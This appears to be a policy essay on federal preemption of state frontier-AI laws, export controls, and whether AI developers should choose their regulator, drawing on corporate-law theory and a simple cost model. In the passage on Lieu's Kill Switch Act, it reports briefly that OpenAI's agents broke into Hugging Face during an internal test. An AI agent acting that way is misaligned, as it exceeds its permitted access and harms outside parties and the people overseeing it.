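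The Great American AI Act would have given preemption of state law a proper legal basis. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Its new federal duties on developers would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

It is uncertain how much the freeze would have covered. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. He relies on a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law already barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court found that the sales ban in effect regulated them. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots for children might be struck down if developers could meet it only by changing how they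 train the model. Bullock also thinks the freeze would almost certainly have covered a Texas law against building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Saxena reports that Trahan's office itself named a California law on disclosing training data as one the freeze would have covered.

Opponents of the freeze included 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, who signed a letter against it in June. One of them, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, later told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

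### OpenAI's reverse federalism

Two days before the draft appeared, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under the plan's "reverse federalism," states would develop rules first, Congress would adopt the ones they agree on, and federal law would then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States would still regulate other subjects, such as protecting children and the environment.

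OpenAI wants Congress to go beyond the state laws and require testing, but not a license, for the most capable models. Once CAISI, the government's AI testing body, had enough staff, these models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could only recommend safeguards, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The plan credits the states with working out good rules but would stop them from developing more. Preemption would be reasonable if the main questions were settled, but OpenAI also writes that policymakers still lack reliable ways to measure AI systems' progress in building their own successors, which it considers possibly the most important frontier safety issue of the decade. States could not experiment with rules on that subject after preemption.

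### What section 9(b) would remove

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause with no expiry date. Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside assessment, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States would keep laws that apply to everyone, most rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and rules for their own purchases.

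The bill does not define "new." A state might argue that a law enacted before the federal one is not new, or that a state copy of a federal duty adds nothing new. The first argument would save California's SB 53, but the sponsors plainly did not intend that. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

Section 9 would also rule out most state licenses. Its second area includes any requirement that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. California could not require Larkfield to get such approval, even though the federal government would not require it either.

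Read literally, section 9 would let a state enact a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like the one in SB 1047, because such a ban involves no disclosure, outside assessment or incident report. The state could not require the audits that would show whether developers were obeying the ban, even though the ban is the harsher law. A court might avoid this odd result by reading the preempted areas more broadly.

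The clause covers AI developers of any size, so it also protects companies that the bill doesn't regulate. The earlier Larkfield, which spent $12 billion and sold nothing, would not need a safety framework or an audit under federal law, and no state could require either.

The bill's timing creates another gap. If it became law on March 1, 2027, states would lose their powers that day, but the Commerce Department would have until August 28 to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Existing developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar complaint about the private verifiers, whose market he expects to take years to develop. Congress could close the gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement takes effect.

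Trahan's outline of November 19 would turn section 9(b) into a floor, but no new bill text had appeared by the end of November, so the July wording is still the only version to analyze. That wording may also still matter politically. Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on January 3, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

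A minimum rule needs a test for which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires audits every six months but gives the auditor less access to the model than federal law does. A court comparing the two laws as a whole would have to weigh frequency against access, and might take years to decide. Comparing them duty by duty would be simpler, because Larkfield would have to undergo audits every six months and give the auditor the access federal law requires. That combination might be stricter than either legislature intended.

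### One national rule or room for the states

The best case for a ceiling is that the risk extends beyond the state that writes the rules. A model built in California could help someone cause a blackout in Ohio, so Ohioans have as much at stake in California's rules as Californians do, but no vote on them. Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, accepts much of this argument. Illinois's law calls for audits but gives no agency express power to write detailed rules for auditors, whom developers will choose and pay. Bullock fears that auditors will compete for business by being undemanding, and thinks only the federal government has the staff and legal powers to prevent it.

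Supporters of preemption also point to the burden of keeping track of many laws. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) argues for temporary preemption on the grounds that fragmented rules threaten national security as well as commerce. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) describes a May discussion where Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws.

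The best evidence for letting states experiment is the federal legislation. Bullock notes that some of the transparency provisions in the June draft came almost word for word from SB 53. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had no such law to copy. States can also legislate more easily than Congress. If Congress set a modest standard in 2027 and then failed to agree on anything stronger, a ceiling would keep that standard in place however dangerous the models became. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

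For disclosure and incident reporting, the case for a minimum standard seems stronger than the case for a single national rule. The three state laws are so similar that complying with all of them costs little more than complying with one, and a developer can usually meet the strictest deadline in every state. The case for a single rule would grow if states began to require separate audits.

The case for a single federal decision is much stronger for licenses. Suppose ten states each ran their own test, and each test wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe models, as in the earlier example. If the errors were independent, a safe model would pass all ten tests only 35 percent of the time. Real tests would share many of their errors, so the figure would be higher, but a developer that wanted to sell nationwide would still need approval from the most cautious state. Congress could give one federal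 agency the decision on release and let states set stricter rules on matters such as reporting and protection for employees.

### The $600 billion estimate

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), chief economist Trevor Wagener calculated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government $600 billion better off through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

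Wagener starts with a projection from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will make the American economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. That is about $659 billion in that year, of which the government would collect roughly 17.3 percent, or $114 billion. Adding the smaller amounts from earlier years brings total revenue to $561 billion.

The trouble is that he credits the whole gain to preemption. His table compares an economy with all of AI's projected benefits to one with none of them, as if AI would add nothing to output for a decade unless Congress overrode the states. His own text claims only that state laws would slow adoption. If they cost the economy a share f of AI's benefits, the lost revenue would be

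f × $561 billion.

If f is 10 percent, preemption would bring in $56 billion over the decade. Wagener gives no evidence for any particular value of f, and a value near 100 percent is hard to believe because AI companies' revenues grew so quickly after states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025.

The other $39 billion would come from cheaper government contracts. Wagener assumes that preemption would raise AI use among professional contractors by 20 percent and that AI makes its users 15 percent more productive. Together, these assumptions give a 3 percent saving on $1.3 trillion of spending. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had used different projections of AI's effects and put the total benefit at up to $269 billion.

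Even a sound version of this estimate would be of little use in judging section 9(b). The estimate covers all state laws aimed at AI, whereas the FRONTIER Act would preempt a few duties that fall mainly on the largest developers. It also leaves out any benefit from the laws that preemption would remove. If one of those laws prevented a $100 billion disaster, that benefit would outweigh the $56 billion.

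### Why moving rarely helps

A company can change the law that governs its internal affairs fairly easily. If Larkfield incorporates in Delaware, Delaware law determines what its directors owe its shareholders, even if all its staff work in California. It can reincorporate in Nevada with a shareholder vote and some paperwork, without moving any staff.

Safety law can instead depend on where a company does business. The FRONTIER Act would cover any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a frontier model, and it does not mention where the company is incorporated. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is headquartered. OpenAI notes that American companies have signed the EU act's code of practice.

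States have some of this power too. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld another California pork law, which banned the sale of meat from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. In the slaughterhouse case a federal statute had overridden the state law, but no federal statute did so here. A state could probably also set conditions for models sold to its residents, unless Congress removed the power.

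To escape, Larkfield would have to give up its American customers. Suppose it sells $6 billion a year to Americans and keeps 10 percent of that as profit. Leaving would avoid the $10 million license and the $167 million delay from the earlier example, but it would cost $600 million in profit every year. Companies do sometimes give up a market. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union, citing uncertain regulation. But Europeans went without those models, so the regulation still had an effect.

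A developer that moved abroad could be harder to punish, because an American court can do little to a company with no staff or property in the United States. But moving would be difficult for a serious developer, which would need to relocate its researchers and obtain a huge number of chips, and the United States restricts chip exports to many countries.

### What a market rule misses

A minimum is hardest to enforce against foreign open-weight models. A Chinese company can post its model's weights online, and an American can download them without paying or signing anything. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment is broad enough to cover this, but a fine of $1 million a day would do little to deter a company with no American assets to seize, and no order can recall copies already downloaded.

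Congress could put duties on American companies that supply foreign models. For example, it could require a cloud provider to obtain proof of a recognized safety evaluation before offering a foreign model to its customers. OpenAI suggests a more limited version, in which federal agencies would ban unevaluated frontier models from government devices and refuse to buy sensitive services that depend on them. Such conditions would give foreign developers that want American business a reason to submit to testing, but they would do little about a criminal who runs the model on his own machines.

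Training abroad raises legal as well as practical problems. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and the Supreme Court has held that a general reference to "foreign commerce" is not clear enough. If Larkfield trained a model in the Persian Gulf and never released it, the company could argue that the FRONTIER Act did not cover the training. Congress could answer that argument by adding a sentence that applies the act to American developers' work abroad, but that sentence would not cover a foreign laboratory that never deals with Americans.

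For those laboratories, the United States relies on controlling computing power. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, though none had shipped by then. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, Tencent's chips could complete 10^26 operations in about eight days at full speed, or about three weeks at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed. One export licensing decision can therefore determine whether a company can train a frontier model.

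Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centers, and the Commerce Department issued a rule against this on November 16. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which lawmakers may attach to the annual defense bill, would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. A less drastic policy would let a data center in a friendly country buy the chips if it identified its customers and refused to host very large training runs without proof of a safety license.

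These controls work only if officials enforce them consistently. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was accused for months of helping supply restricted chips to China before Commerce put it on a trade blacklist on November 23. Better training methods will also weaken the controls, for the same reason they weaken a fixed compute threshold.

A rule based on sales can miss danger inside an American company too. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down powerful systems, but it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill as written might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The FRONTIER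 Act handles such cases better because its emergency orders could restrict internal use. A model used only inside a company is never sold, so the law has to apply to the company or its computers.

### Accepting another country's tests

If many countries demanded their own tests, a developer would face the problem of the ten states on a larger scale. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts certain work by the others' regulators. American and European drug regulators already rely on each other's factory inspections, so they don't both have to visit the same plant. OpenAI wants common standards that would let one AI audit count in several jurisdictions. The June draft would have directed federal agencies to form alliances with friendly governments on technical standards.

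When regulators accept each other's approvals, they also accept each other's mistakes. European regulators had largely accepted the American certification of the 737 MAX. After the second crash in 2019, they grounded the aircraft before the FAA did and insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. An error in approving an AI model could be worse, since every country that relied on the approval would have the same dangerous model in use at once.

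It would be safer for countries to share evidence but make their own decisions. British testers could examine Larkfield's model for cyber abilities and send the results to an American agency, which would decide whether the results were good enough and add its own tests. Larkfield would avoid repeating months of work. But if the United States had to accept a British approval as final, Larkfield could apply in whichever country had the least demanding review.

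## The argument over letting firms choose their regulator

Since the 1970s, a group of American legal scholars has argued that companies allowed to choose their own regulator often choose well rather than picking the weakest one, and that regulators who compete for them write better rules. They developed the argument for company law and later extended it to the sale of shares. Whether it carries over to AI depends mostly on who bears the harm when a company chooses badly.

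### Company charters and the race to the bottom

An American company can choose which state's law governs its internal affairs, and it pays that state a yearly franchise tax, so states have a reason to compete for incorporations. Delaware has long been the most successful.

William Cary, a Columbia law professor who had chaired the SEC, attacked this system in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). He argued that managers effectively decide where to incorporate, so a state that wants incorporation fees will write laws that suit managers, even at the shareholders' expense. Other states must then do the same or lose the business. Cary called this a race for the bottom. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies but still let them incorporate wherever they liked.

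Ralph Winter, then a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked the price of shares. Suppose a founder wants to sell a company that earns $100 million a year. Investors who want a 10 percent return will pay $1 billion. If the state's law lets managers divert $10 million a year to themselves, investors expect only $90 million a year and will pay $900 million. The founder gets $100 million less, so she has a good reason to choose a state that forbids this. A company under bad law would also pay more to raise money later, and its low share price would attract buyers who might replace the managers. On this view, states that want fees will compete to offer laws that investors like, in what later writers called a race to the top.

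Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel built this into a general theory in *The Corporate Contract* (1989). They treated a company as a set of voluntary contracts among its founders, managers and investors, a view called contractarian. In their view, state law supplies standard terms so that companies need not write their own, and companies should normally be free to change them. Lawmakers do not need to work out which terms are best, because founders who choose bad ones get less for their shares.

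### Choosing a securities regulator

Federal law sets disclosure and fraud rules for every company that sells shares to the American public. Romano (1998), in *Empowering Investors*, proposed making these rules optional. A company could choose the rules of the federal government, a state or another country, and only those rules would apply to its shares.

Romano rejected the obvious objection that dishonest founders would pick a regime that excused fraud. She called it "silly" to think that investors would choose such regimes. She expected them to refuse the shares or pay less for them, much as lenders charge a risky borrower more interest. Small investors would not have to study the law themselves. Institutions such as pension funds and insurers held half of all American shares in 1995, and Romano expected their trading to set prices that everyone else could rely on. As safeguards, she would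 require a company to tell buyers which regime applied and to win a shareholder vote before changing it.

Romano also argued that a market failure can justify a rule without justifying a single regulator, because several governments could compete to write the rule. If companies left alone would disclose too little, investors would want a regime that compels disclosure, some state would offer one, and companies would join it to get a better price for their shares. She expected competing regulators to make fewer mistakes than a monopoly, because a regulator with bad rules would lose companies to its rivals.

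The argument works only if buyers know which rules apply and roughly what they are worth, and the price reflects that knowledge. The people harmed by a bad rule must also be the ones negotiating the price. Easterbrook and Fischel accepted this last condition, defending the parties' terms only where the parties bear the full costs of their decisions. The condition is easy to forget in company law, because shareholders bear most of the cost of a dishonest manager. But if criminals use Larkfield's model to cause a blackout and a hospital patient dies, she may never have bought anything from Larkfield, in which case her interests could not have affected the price.

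### Objections on behalf of investors

Some critics doubt that the market protects even investors. Rauterberg and Sanga recount that the 1989 debate, which filled an issue of the Columbia Law Review, concerned large public companies whose many small shareholders had little reason to study a proposal. One contributor, Jeffrey Gordon, worried that managers would use this apathy to change the rules after investors had bought their shares.

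Suppose the managers of a company worth $10 billion propose moving it to a state whose law will let them take $100 million for themselves. Someone who owns $10,000 of shares would lose $100, less than a lawyer would charge to explain the proposal. The managers can also tie the move to something shareholders want, such as a special dividend. The share price may fall afterward, but the current owners bear that loss, not a founder who sold her shares years ago. Winter's argument is therefore much stronger for the rules a company starts with than for later changes.

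Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, drew the same distinction in 1989 and wanted tighter limits on later changes. In *Competing Views on the Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (2022), he still disagrees with Easterbrook and Fischel about both contractual freedom and competition among states. An AI developer could exploit the same weakness by choosing a demanding regulator while it looked for its first large customers, then moving to a more lenient one once they depended on its model.

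Another objection is that the people who choose a regulator may not value what makes it good. Macey (2025) argues that Delaware's law is an outstanding product that is failing because the people who decide whether to buy it place little value on its strengths, or even dislike them. A controlling shareholder who expects to be sued, for example, may see an independent and expert court as a reason to leave.

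Delaware's response to the threat of companies leaving shows the risk of a regulator depending on a few important customers. In 2024 a Delaware judge canceled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and Musk told other companies never to incorporate there. Lund and Talley (2025) report in *Should Corporate Law Go Private?* that lawyers at a firm representing Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in other Delaware cases helped draft a bill over a weekend in February 2025. The bill made it harder for shareholders to challenge controlling owners and inspect company records. The drafters bypassed the bar association committee that usually prepares such bills, and the legislature passed the bill that spring.

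Lund and Talley do not think Delaware's bill fits either a race to the top or a race to the bottom. Companies need different things from the law, so no single version is best or worst for all of them, and interest groups influence what each state offers. They conclude that the bill probably did not even improve Delaware's competitive position. The danger may be greater for an AI regulator funded by fees, because it would depend on a handful of developers that could leave.

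Better information and fairer votes might resolve most of these objections, because the people who need protection own shares and can take part in the decision. Those remedies do not protect people outside the company.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

Merritt Fox, a law professor who defended compulsory disclosure in 1999, argued that disclosing information costs a company more than it costs society. Suppose a company could spend $1 million preparing sales figures for each product, which would give investors $5 million worth of better information. Publishing the figures would also help rivals take $10 million of the company's profit. The company counts a cost of $11 million and chooses a regime that lets it stay silent. But the $10 million would only move from one business to others, so disclosure would cost society $1 million, less than the $5 million benefit to investors. If every company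 reasons this way, they will all disclose too little.

Romano had already answered a version of this objection in 1998. She argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so they gain on a company's rivals what they lose on the company itself, and they will prefer the regime that requires disclosure. She and Fox continued the argument in 2001, when a journal published Romano's *The Need for Competition in International Securities Regulation* and his response in the same issue.

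Her answer works better for some decisions than for others. Investors who already own shares in the company and its rivals could vote for a regime that requires disclosure. But when the founder first sells shares, investors who also own shares in the rivals will benefit from the disclosure whether or not they buy shares in this company. They have no reason to pay extra for disclosure, so the founder has no reason to offer it.

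The same reasoning gives AI investors some interest in safety. A pension fund that owns part of Larkfield probably also owns shares in power companies, factories and insurers, all of which would lose money in a blackout. If the fund chose Larkfield's regulator, it would count some of that damage, but not the deaths or the wages lost by people with no savings. But founders or a few large investors often control AI developers, and they may have much of their wealth in the one company.

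Romano would not have let brokerage firms choose their regulator, because a firm's owners would make the choice, while the rules exist to protect its customers, who may want something different. She was cautious about mutual funds that their customers don't own for the same reason. Concern for its reputation gives a brokerage firm some reason to choose well, but Romano thought it a weaker reason than the share price gives a company selling its own shares. If owners cannot be trusted to choose for paying customers, who can take their business elsewhere, it is hard to see why they should choose for people who have no dealings with the firm. Her case for choice therefore does not cover most of the harms that a frontier AI license is meant to prevent.

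Pargendler (2026) argues more broadly in *Deprogramming Corporations* that American scholars who treat company law as a contract, or as a product that states sell, have narrowed the subject and obscured externalities and inequality. This seems a fair description of what these scholars chose to study. But Easterbrook and Fischel did make their conclusion conditional on there being no harm to strangers. The mistake would be to apply it to an industry that does not meet that condition.

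### A small model of the choice

The disagreement between Cary and Winter can be restated as a question about how much of the harm a company pays for. Let c be the yearly cost of complying with a regulator's rules and h the expected harm that remains under them, meaning the damage from a disaster multiplied by its probability. Let λ (lambda) be the share of that harm the company bears itself, from 0 to 1. A company that considers only money will choose the regulator with the lowest

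c + λh,

while society as a whole does best under the one with the lowest

c + h.

Suppose Larkfield can choose between two regulators. The strict one costs it $300 million a year and leaves $100 million of expected harm. The lenient one costs it $50 million and leaves $1 billion. The total cost to society is $400 million under the strict regulator and $1.05 billion under the lenient one, so the strict one is better by $650 million.

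The strict regulator costs Larkfield an extra $250 million and prevents $900 million of harm. Larkfield will choose it only if λ, its own share of that harm, is greater than 250/900, or about 0.28.

| λ | Larkfield's cost under the strict regulator | Larkfield's cost under the lenient regulator | Larkfield's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $310 million | $150 million | Lenient |
| 0.25 | $325 million | $300 million | Lenient |
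| 0.3 | $330 million | $350 million | Strict |
| 1 | $400 million | $1,050 million | Strict |

If λ is 0.1, Larkfield saves $160 million by choosing the lenient regulator, and society loses $650 million. Larkfield's managers can be honest and know exactly how large the harm is, and still choose the lenient regulator, because other people will bear nine-tenths of the harm.

The figures are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. If the strict regulator could do the same work for $100 million, the extra cost would fall to $50 million, and Larkfield would choose it whenever λ was above about 0.06. An efficient regulator can therefore attract companies that would avoid a wasteful one. If the strict regulator instead cost $1.2 billion, the total under it would be $1.3 billion, and society would also be better off with the lenient one.

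### Making the developer pay for more of the harm

Liability is the most direct way to raise λ, but it works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose the $1 billion of expected harm under the lenient regulator comes from a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage, and the strict regulator reduces that chance to 0.1 percent. Larkfield has $10 billion in assets. Even if a court held it responsible for all the damage, it could pay for only a tenth, so λ would be 0.1. If victims could prove their case only half the time, λ would be 0.05. A court could award higher damages to make up for the cases victims cannot prove, but Larkfield still could not pay more than its $10 billion.

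For λ to pass 0.28, Larkfield would need about $28 billion in assets and would have to be certain to be held liable. The largest developers may be worth far more than that, so their λ would depend mainly on whether victims could trace the attack to a particular model and whether the developer was legally responsible for a criminal's use of it. Liability would also work much better if the same $1 billion of expected harm came as 10,000 ordinary accidents of $100,000 each, because Larkfield could pay for all of them. Letting firms choose their regulator is therefore less risky for everyday errors than for catastrophes.

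Compulsory insurance could make up for Larkfield's lack of assets. If the law required Larkfield to carry $18 billion of cover, $28 billion would be at stake in a disaster, including its own $10 billion. Moving to the lenient regulator would raise the insurer's expected costs by $162 million a year and Larkfield's own by $90 million. If the insurer passed on its share through the premium, Larkfield would face $252 million in added costs, slightly more than the $250 million it would save on compliance, so it would stay with the strict regulator.

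But the insurer has to know which regulator is safer. If it charged the same premium under both, only the $90 million would affect Larkfield's choice, and Larkfield would go to the lenient regulator. An insurer would have trouble setting the right premium without a record of AI disasters. It might also refuse to offer so much cover. American nuclear operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each large reactor site. If an accident cost more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors would contribute, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. An industry with five to ten leading companies would find it harder to share an $18 billion loss.

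Customers might also pay for safety. When λ is 0.1, Larkfield saves $160 million by choosing the lenient regulator, so it would choose the strict one if that brought in more than this amount in extra profit. With $6 billion in sales, a 2.7 percent price increase would be enough if no customers left. Banks and hospitals might well pay that much for a model that kept their records private and rarely failed. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards against an attack on somebody else's power station, and a customer planning such an attack would prefer the lenient regulator. Government buyers are supposed to consider the public's interest as well as their own, so they could help by buying only from developers under strict regulators.

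Legislators could also lower λ without meaning to. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would encourage developers to join an approved private overseer by protecting those that do from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. In return, they would have to meet a heightened standard of care. But if every overseer's approval gave the same protection, a developer choosing between a strict overseer and a lenient one would have less to fear from the lenient one. The standard that all of them had to meet would then matter a great deal.

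### A floor under every regulator

Cary proposed federal minimum standards for company law, with free choice above them. The model shows how the same arrangement could work for AI. Suppose five regulators compete for Larkfield, with λ at 0.1. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Regulator | Compliance cost | Expected harm | Total for society | Larkfield's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
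| 1 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 310 |
| 2 | 240 | 130 | 370 | 253 |
| 3 | 180 | 200 | 380 | 200 |
| 4 | 120 | 450 | 570 | 165 |
| 5 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 150 |

Larkfield's own cost falls at every step from regulator 1 to regulator 5, so a regulator can always win the company's business by being more lenient than the last. This is the race that Cary described. If Larkfield bore all the harm, its own cost would be the figure in the fourth column. It would then choose regulator 2, the best for society, and the others would have to copy regulator 2 to win it back. The same companies and regulators would then be in Winter's race to the top.

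Now suppose the law forbids regulators from leaving more than $200 million of expected harm. Regulators 4 and 5 must tighten their rules or close, and Larkfield chooses regulator 3. Society's total is $380 million, only $10 million worse than the best available. It is also $20 million better than if regulator 1 had a monopoly, because regulator 3 saves more in compliance costs than it adds in expected harm. If the minimum rules are sound, a company's wish to save money does limited damage and may be useful.

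But nobody can measure expected harm directly, so the law would have to express the floor through things officials can check, such as the tests a regulator runs, the security it demands and the number of inspectors it employs. A regulator could then save money on whatever the law left out. If regulator 3 met every written requirement but its poor tests actually left $600 million of expected harm, society's total would be $780 million, though an official comparing the two regulators on paper would still see a success.

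A floor also depends on the government's competence, which supporters of choice tend to doubt. One could fairly ask why officials who know enough to set the minimum should not regulate firms directly. One answer, in line with the advice of Schuett and colleagues, is that judging whether a method works well enough takes less knowledge than inventing it. Officials could, for example, give several regulators a model with a known hidden flaw and see which ones found it. They would still need skilled staff and access to the models. A government without either could not enforce a floor, and competition between regulators would be most dangerous under those conditions.

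### What would still favor choice

The case for several regulators is strongest where nobody yet knows the right method. Ball expects people to solve AI safety problems piece by piece, and thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He would therefore let overseers try different approaches, and takes no position on which is best. If a single agency adopted a test that missed an important danger, every developer would depend on that test, whereas with several regulators, one might catch what the others missed.

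Experiments are useful only if someone can tell which one worked, and disasters are too rare to show this quickly. Suppose five developers use the lenient regulator, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a catastrophe every year. There is still about a 60 percent chance that none of them has one in ten years, in which case the regulator's low fees would look like efficiency. Romano's regulators would get faster feedback, because share prices can respond to news within days. AI regulators would need to be compared on other evidence, such as reports of near misses and surprise tests by a second examiner.

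Competing bodies might also attract more expertise. One could specialize in cyberattacks and another in biological weapons, and both could offer the salaries needed to hire people away from AI companies. Ball adds that rival developers who share safety information directly may violate antitrust law, so an overseer could pass it between them. He recognizes that a single government agency could also do much of this. The argument therefore supports having a capable intermediary more than it supports letting developers choose one.

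A stronger argument for choice is that a company could leave a regime that turned out badly, which is partly why Romano valued competition. If the only regulator is slow, vindictive or too close to a company's rivals, the company can only sue or seek an act of Congress, and either could take longer than its model stays useful. If an agency favored established developers and held up a newcomer's application for six months, at a cost of $167 million by the earlier estimate, the newcomer would gain a lot from being able to apply elsewhere. The threat of losing applicants might also make the agency work faster.

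Being able to choose a regulator would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when it withdrew its models because of an export-control directive, since a second licensing body could not have overruled the Commerce Department. Switching regulators protects a developer only if the law also stops other officials from restricting the same model for the same reasons.

A careless company that is about to be refused a license could also switch regulators. Congress could forbid developers with a pending application or an unresolved safety finding to move, and require the old regulator to send its complete file to the new one. It would also have to decide who must consent to a move, the question that Rauterberg and Sanga ask about changes to company rules. Romano proposed giving shareholders the vote because they would bear the losses from a bad move. Here the public would bear most of the harm,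 so somebody would have to consent on its behalf. A court or a separate supervisory office could do this. The company's current regulator should not, because a bad regulator could then stop companies from leaving.

Most of these benefits do not require developers to choose their regulator. The government could approve several regulators and assign each developer to one at random for a few years. The regulators could still try different methods, and comparisons between them would be fairer because the riskiest companies could not all choose the most lenient one. A regulator would gain nothing by pleasing the companies it examined. A developer that could show bias or unreasonable delay could ask for a different regulator, but not choose which one.

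Assignment would give up the information in a company's decision to leave, which is the main thing Romano wanted from competition. Larkfield knows better than any official which rules waste its time, and a regulator that kept losing companies would have reason to ask why. The information is reliable when the company pays for most of the harm. When λ is 0.1, Larkfield would leave an effective regulator as well as a wasteful one, so officials could not tell from its departure which kind of regulator it had left.

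## Evidence from industries where firms chose their overseer

Ordinary companies, banks, polluting factories and aircraft makers have all had some say in who oversees them. The evidence on the results is weakest for company charters, where the argument for letting firms choose began, and strongest for factory audits in India.

### The value of a Delaware charter

If companies choose the law that investors like best, as Winter argued, companies under the most popular law, Delaware's, should be worth more. Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, tested this on American public companies from 1981 to 1996. He compared Delaware companies with those incorporated elsewhere using Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. After allowing for differences in size, industry, profitability and the managers' own shareholdings, he found that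 the Delaware companies were worth about 5 percent more.

This premium changed far more from year to year than Delaware law did, so the law is unlikely to be the cause. *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2002) notes that Daines's results put the premium at 12 percent in 1986, 5 percent in 1987, 4 percent in 1991 and 12 percent in 1992. In five of the 16 years, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

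Bebchuk and colleagues suspect that the companies themselves differed. New York law firms, for example, may tend to recommend Delaware and also have clients with more ambitious managers. Daines tried to rule out such differences by comparing older companies and allowing for the prestige of the bank that first sold each company's shares. These checks help, but they do not explain why two apparently identical companies would make different choices if one choice was worth 5 percent more.

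Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, later refined Daines's method and found a premium only for small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 percent of his sample by size, had no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. Daines's premium may also not apply to companies with a controlling shareholder, such as Meta. *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) notes that Daines linked the premium particularly to the law on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. That law hardly matters where one shareholder can block any sale.

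Even a reliable premium would not settle the main question. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) notes that these studies typically compare Delaware with everywhere else and do not test particular laws. Delaware could also be just the best of a poor set, since investors might prefer it for its experienced judges even if every state tried to please managers.

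Researchers have also looked at which laws attract companies. Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania passed unusually strong laws against hostile takeovers, protecting managers from buyers who might replace them. Share prices of companies there fell, but Bebchuk and colleagues found no sign that the states lost companies as a result. More generally, states with more takeover defenses kept and attracted more companies, as Cary would have predicted.

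Eldar and Magnolfi, in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, studied where companies chose to incorporate between 1995 and 2013 and reached a different conclusion. Most companies disliked laws that protect managers, and Nevada, whose laws protect them heavily, gained incorporations by attracting small companies that liked such laws. This is probably the better evidence about the typical company, because it covers many years and accounts for companies' reluctance to move. But it also shows that a lenient state can do well by attracting a minority of companies, and a lenient AI regulator might need only one or two developers to do the same.

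### Departures from Delaware

All these studies assume that states compete. *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (Kahan and Kamar, 2002) argued that almost none of them did. Kahan and Kamar calculated the yearly tax that each state would collect from a typical public company with no business there. Delaware would collect $150,000, Nevada $85 and Texas nothing. Nevada had about 200 public companies from other states, so its yearly report fee brought in at most $17,000 from them, too little for any state to rewrite its laws. If Kahan and Kamar were right, the early studies are mostly evidence about a near-monopoly.

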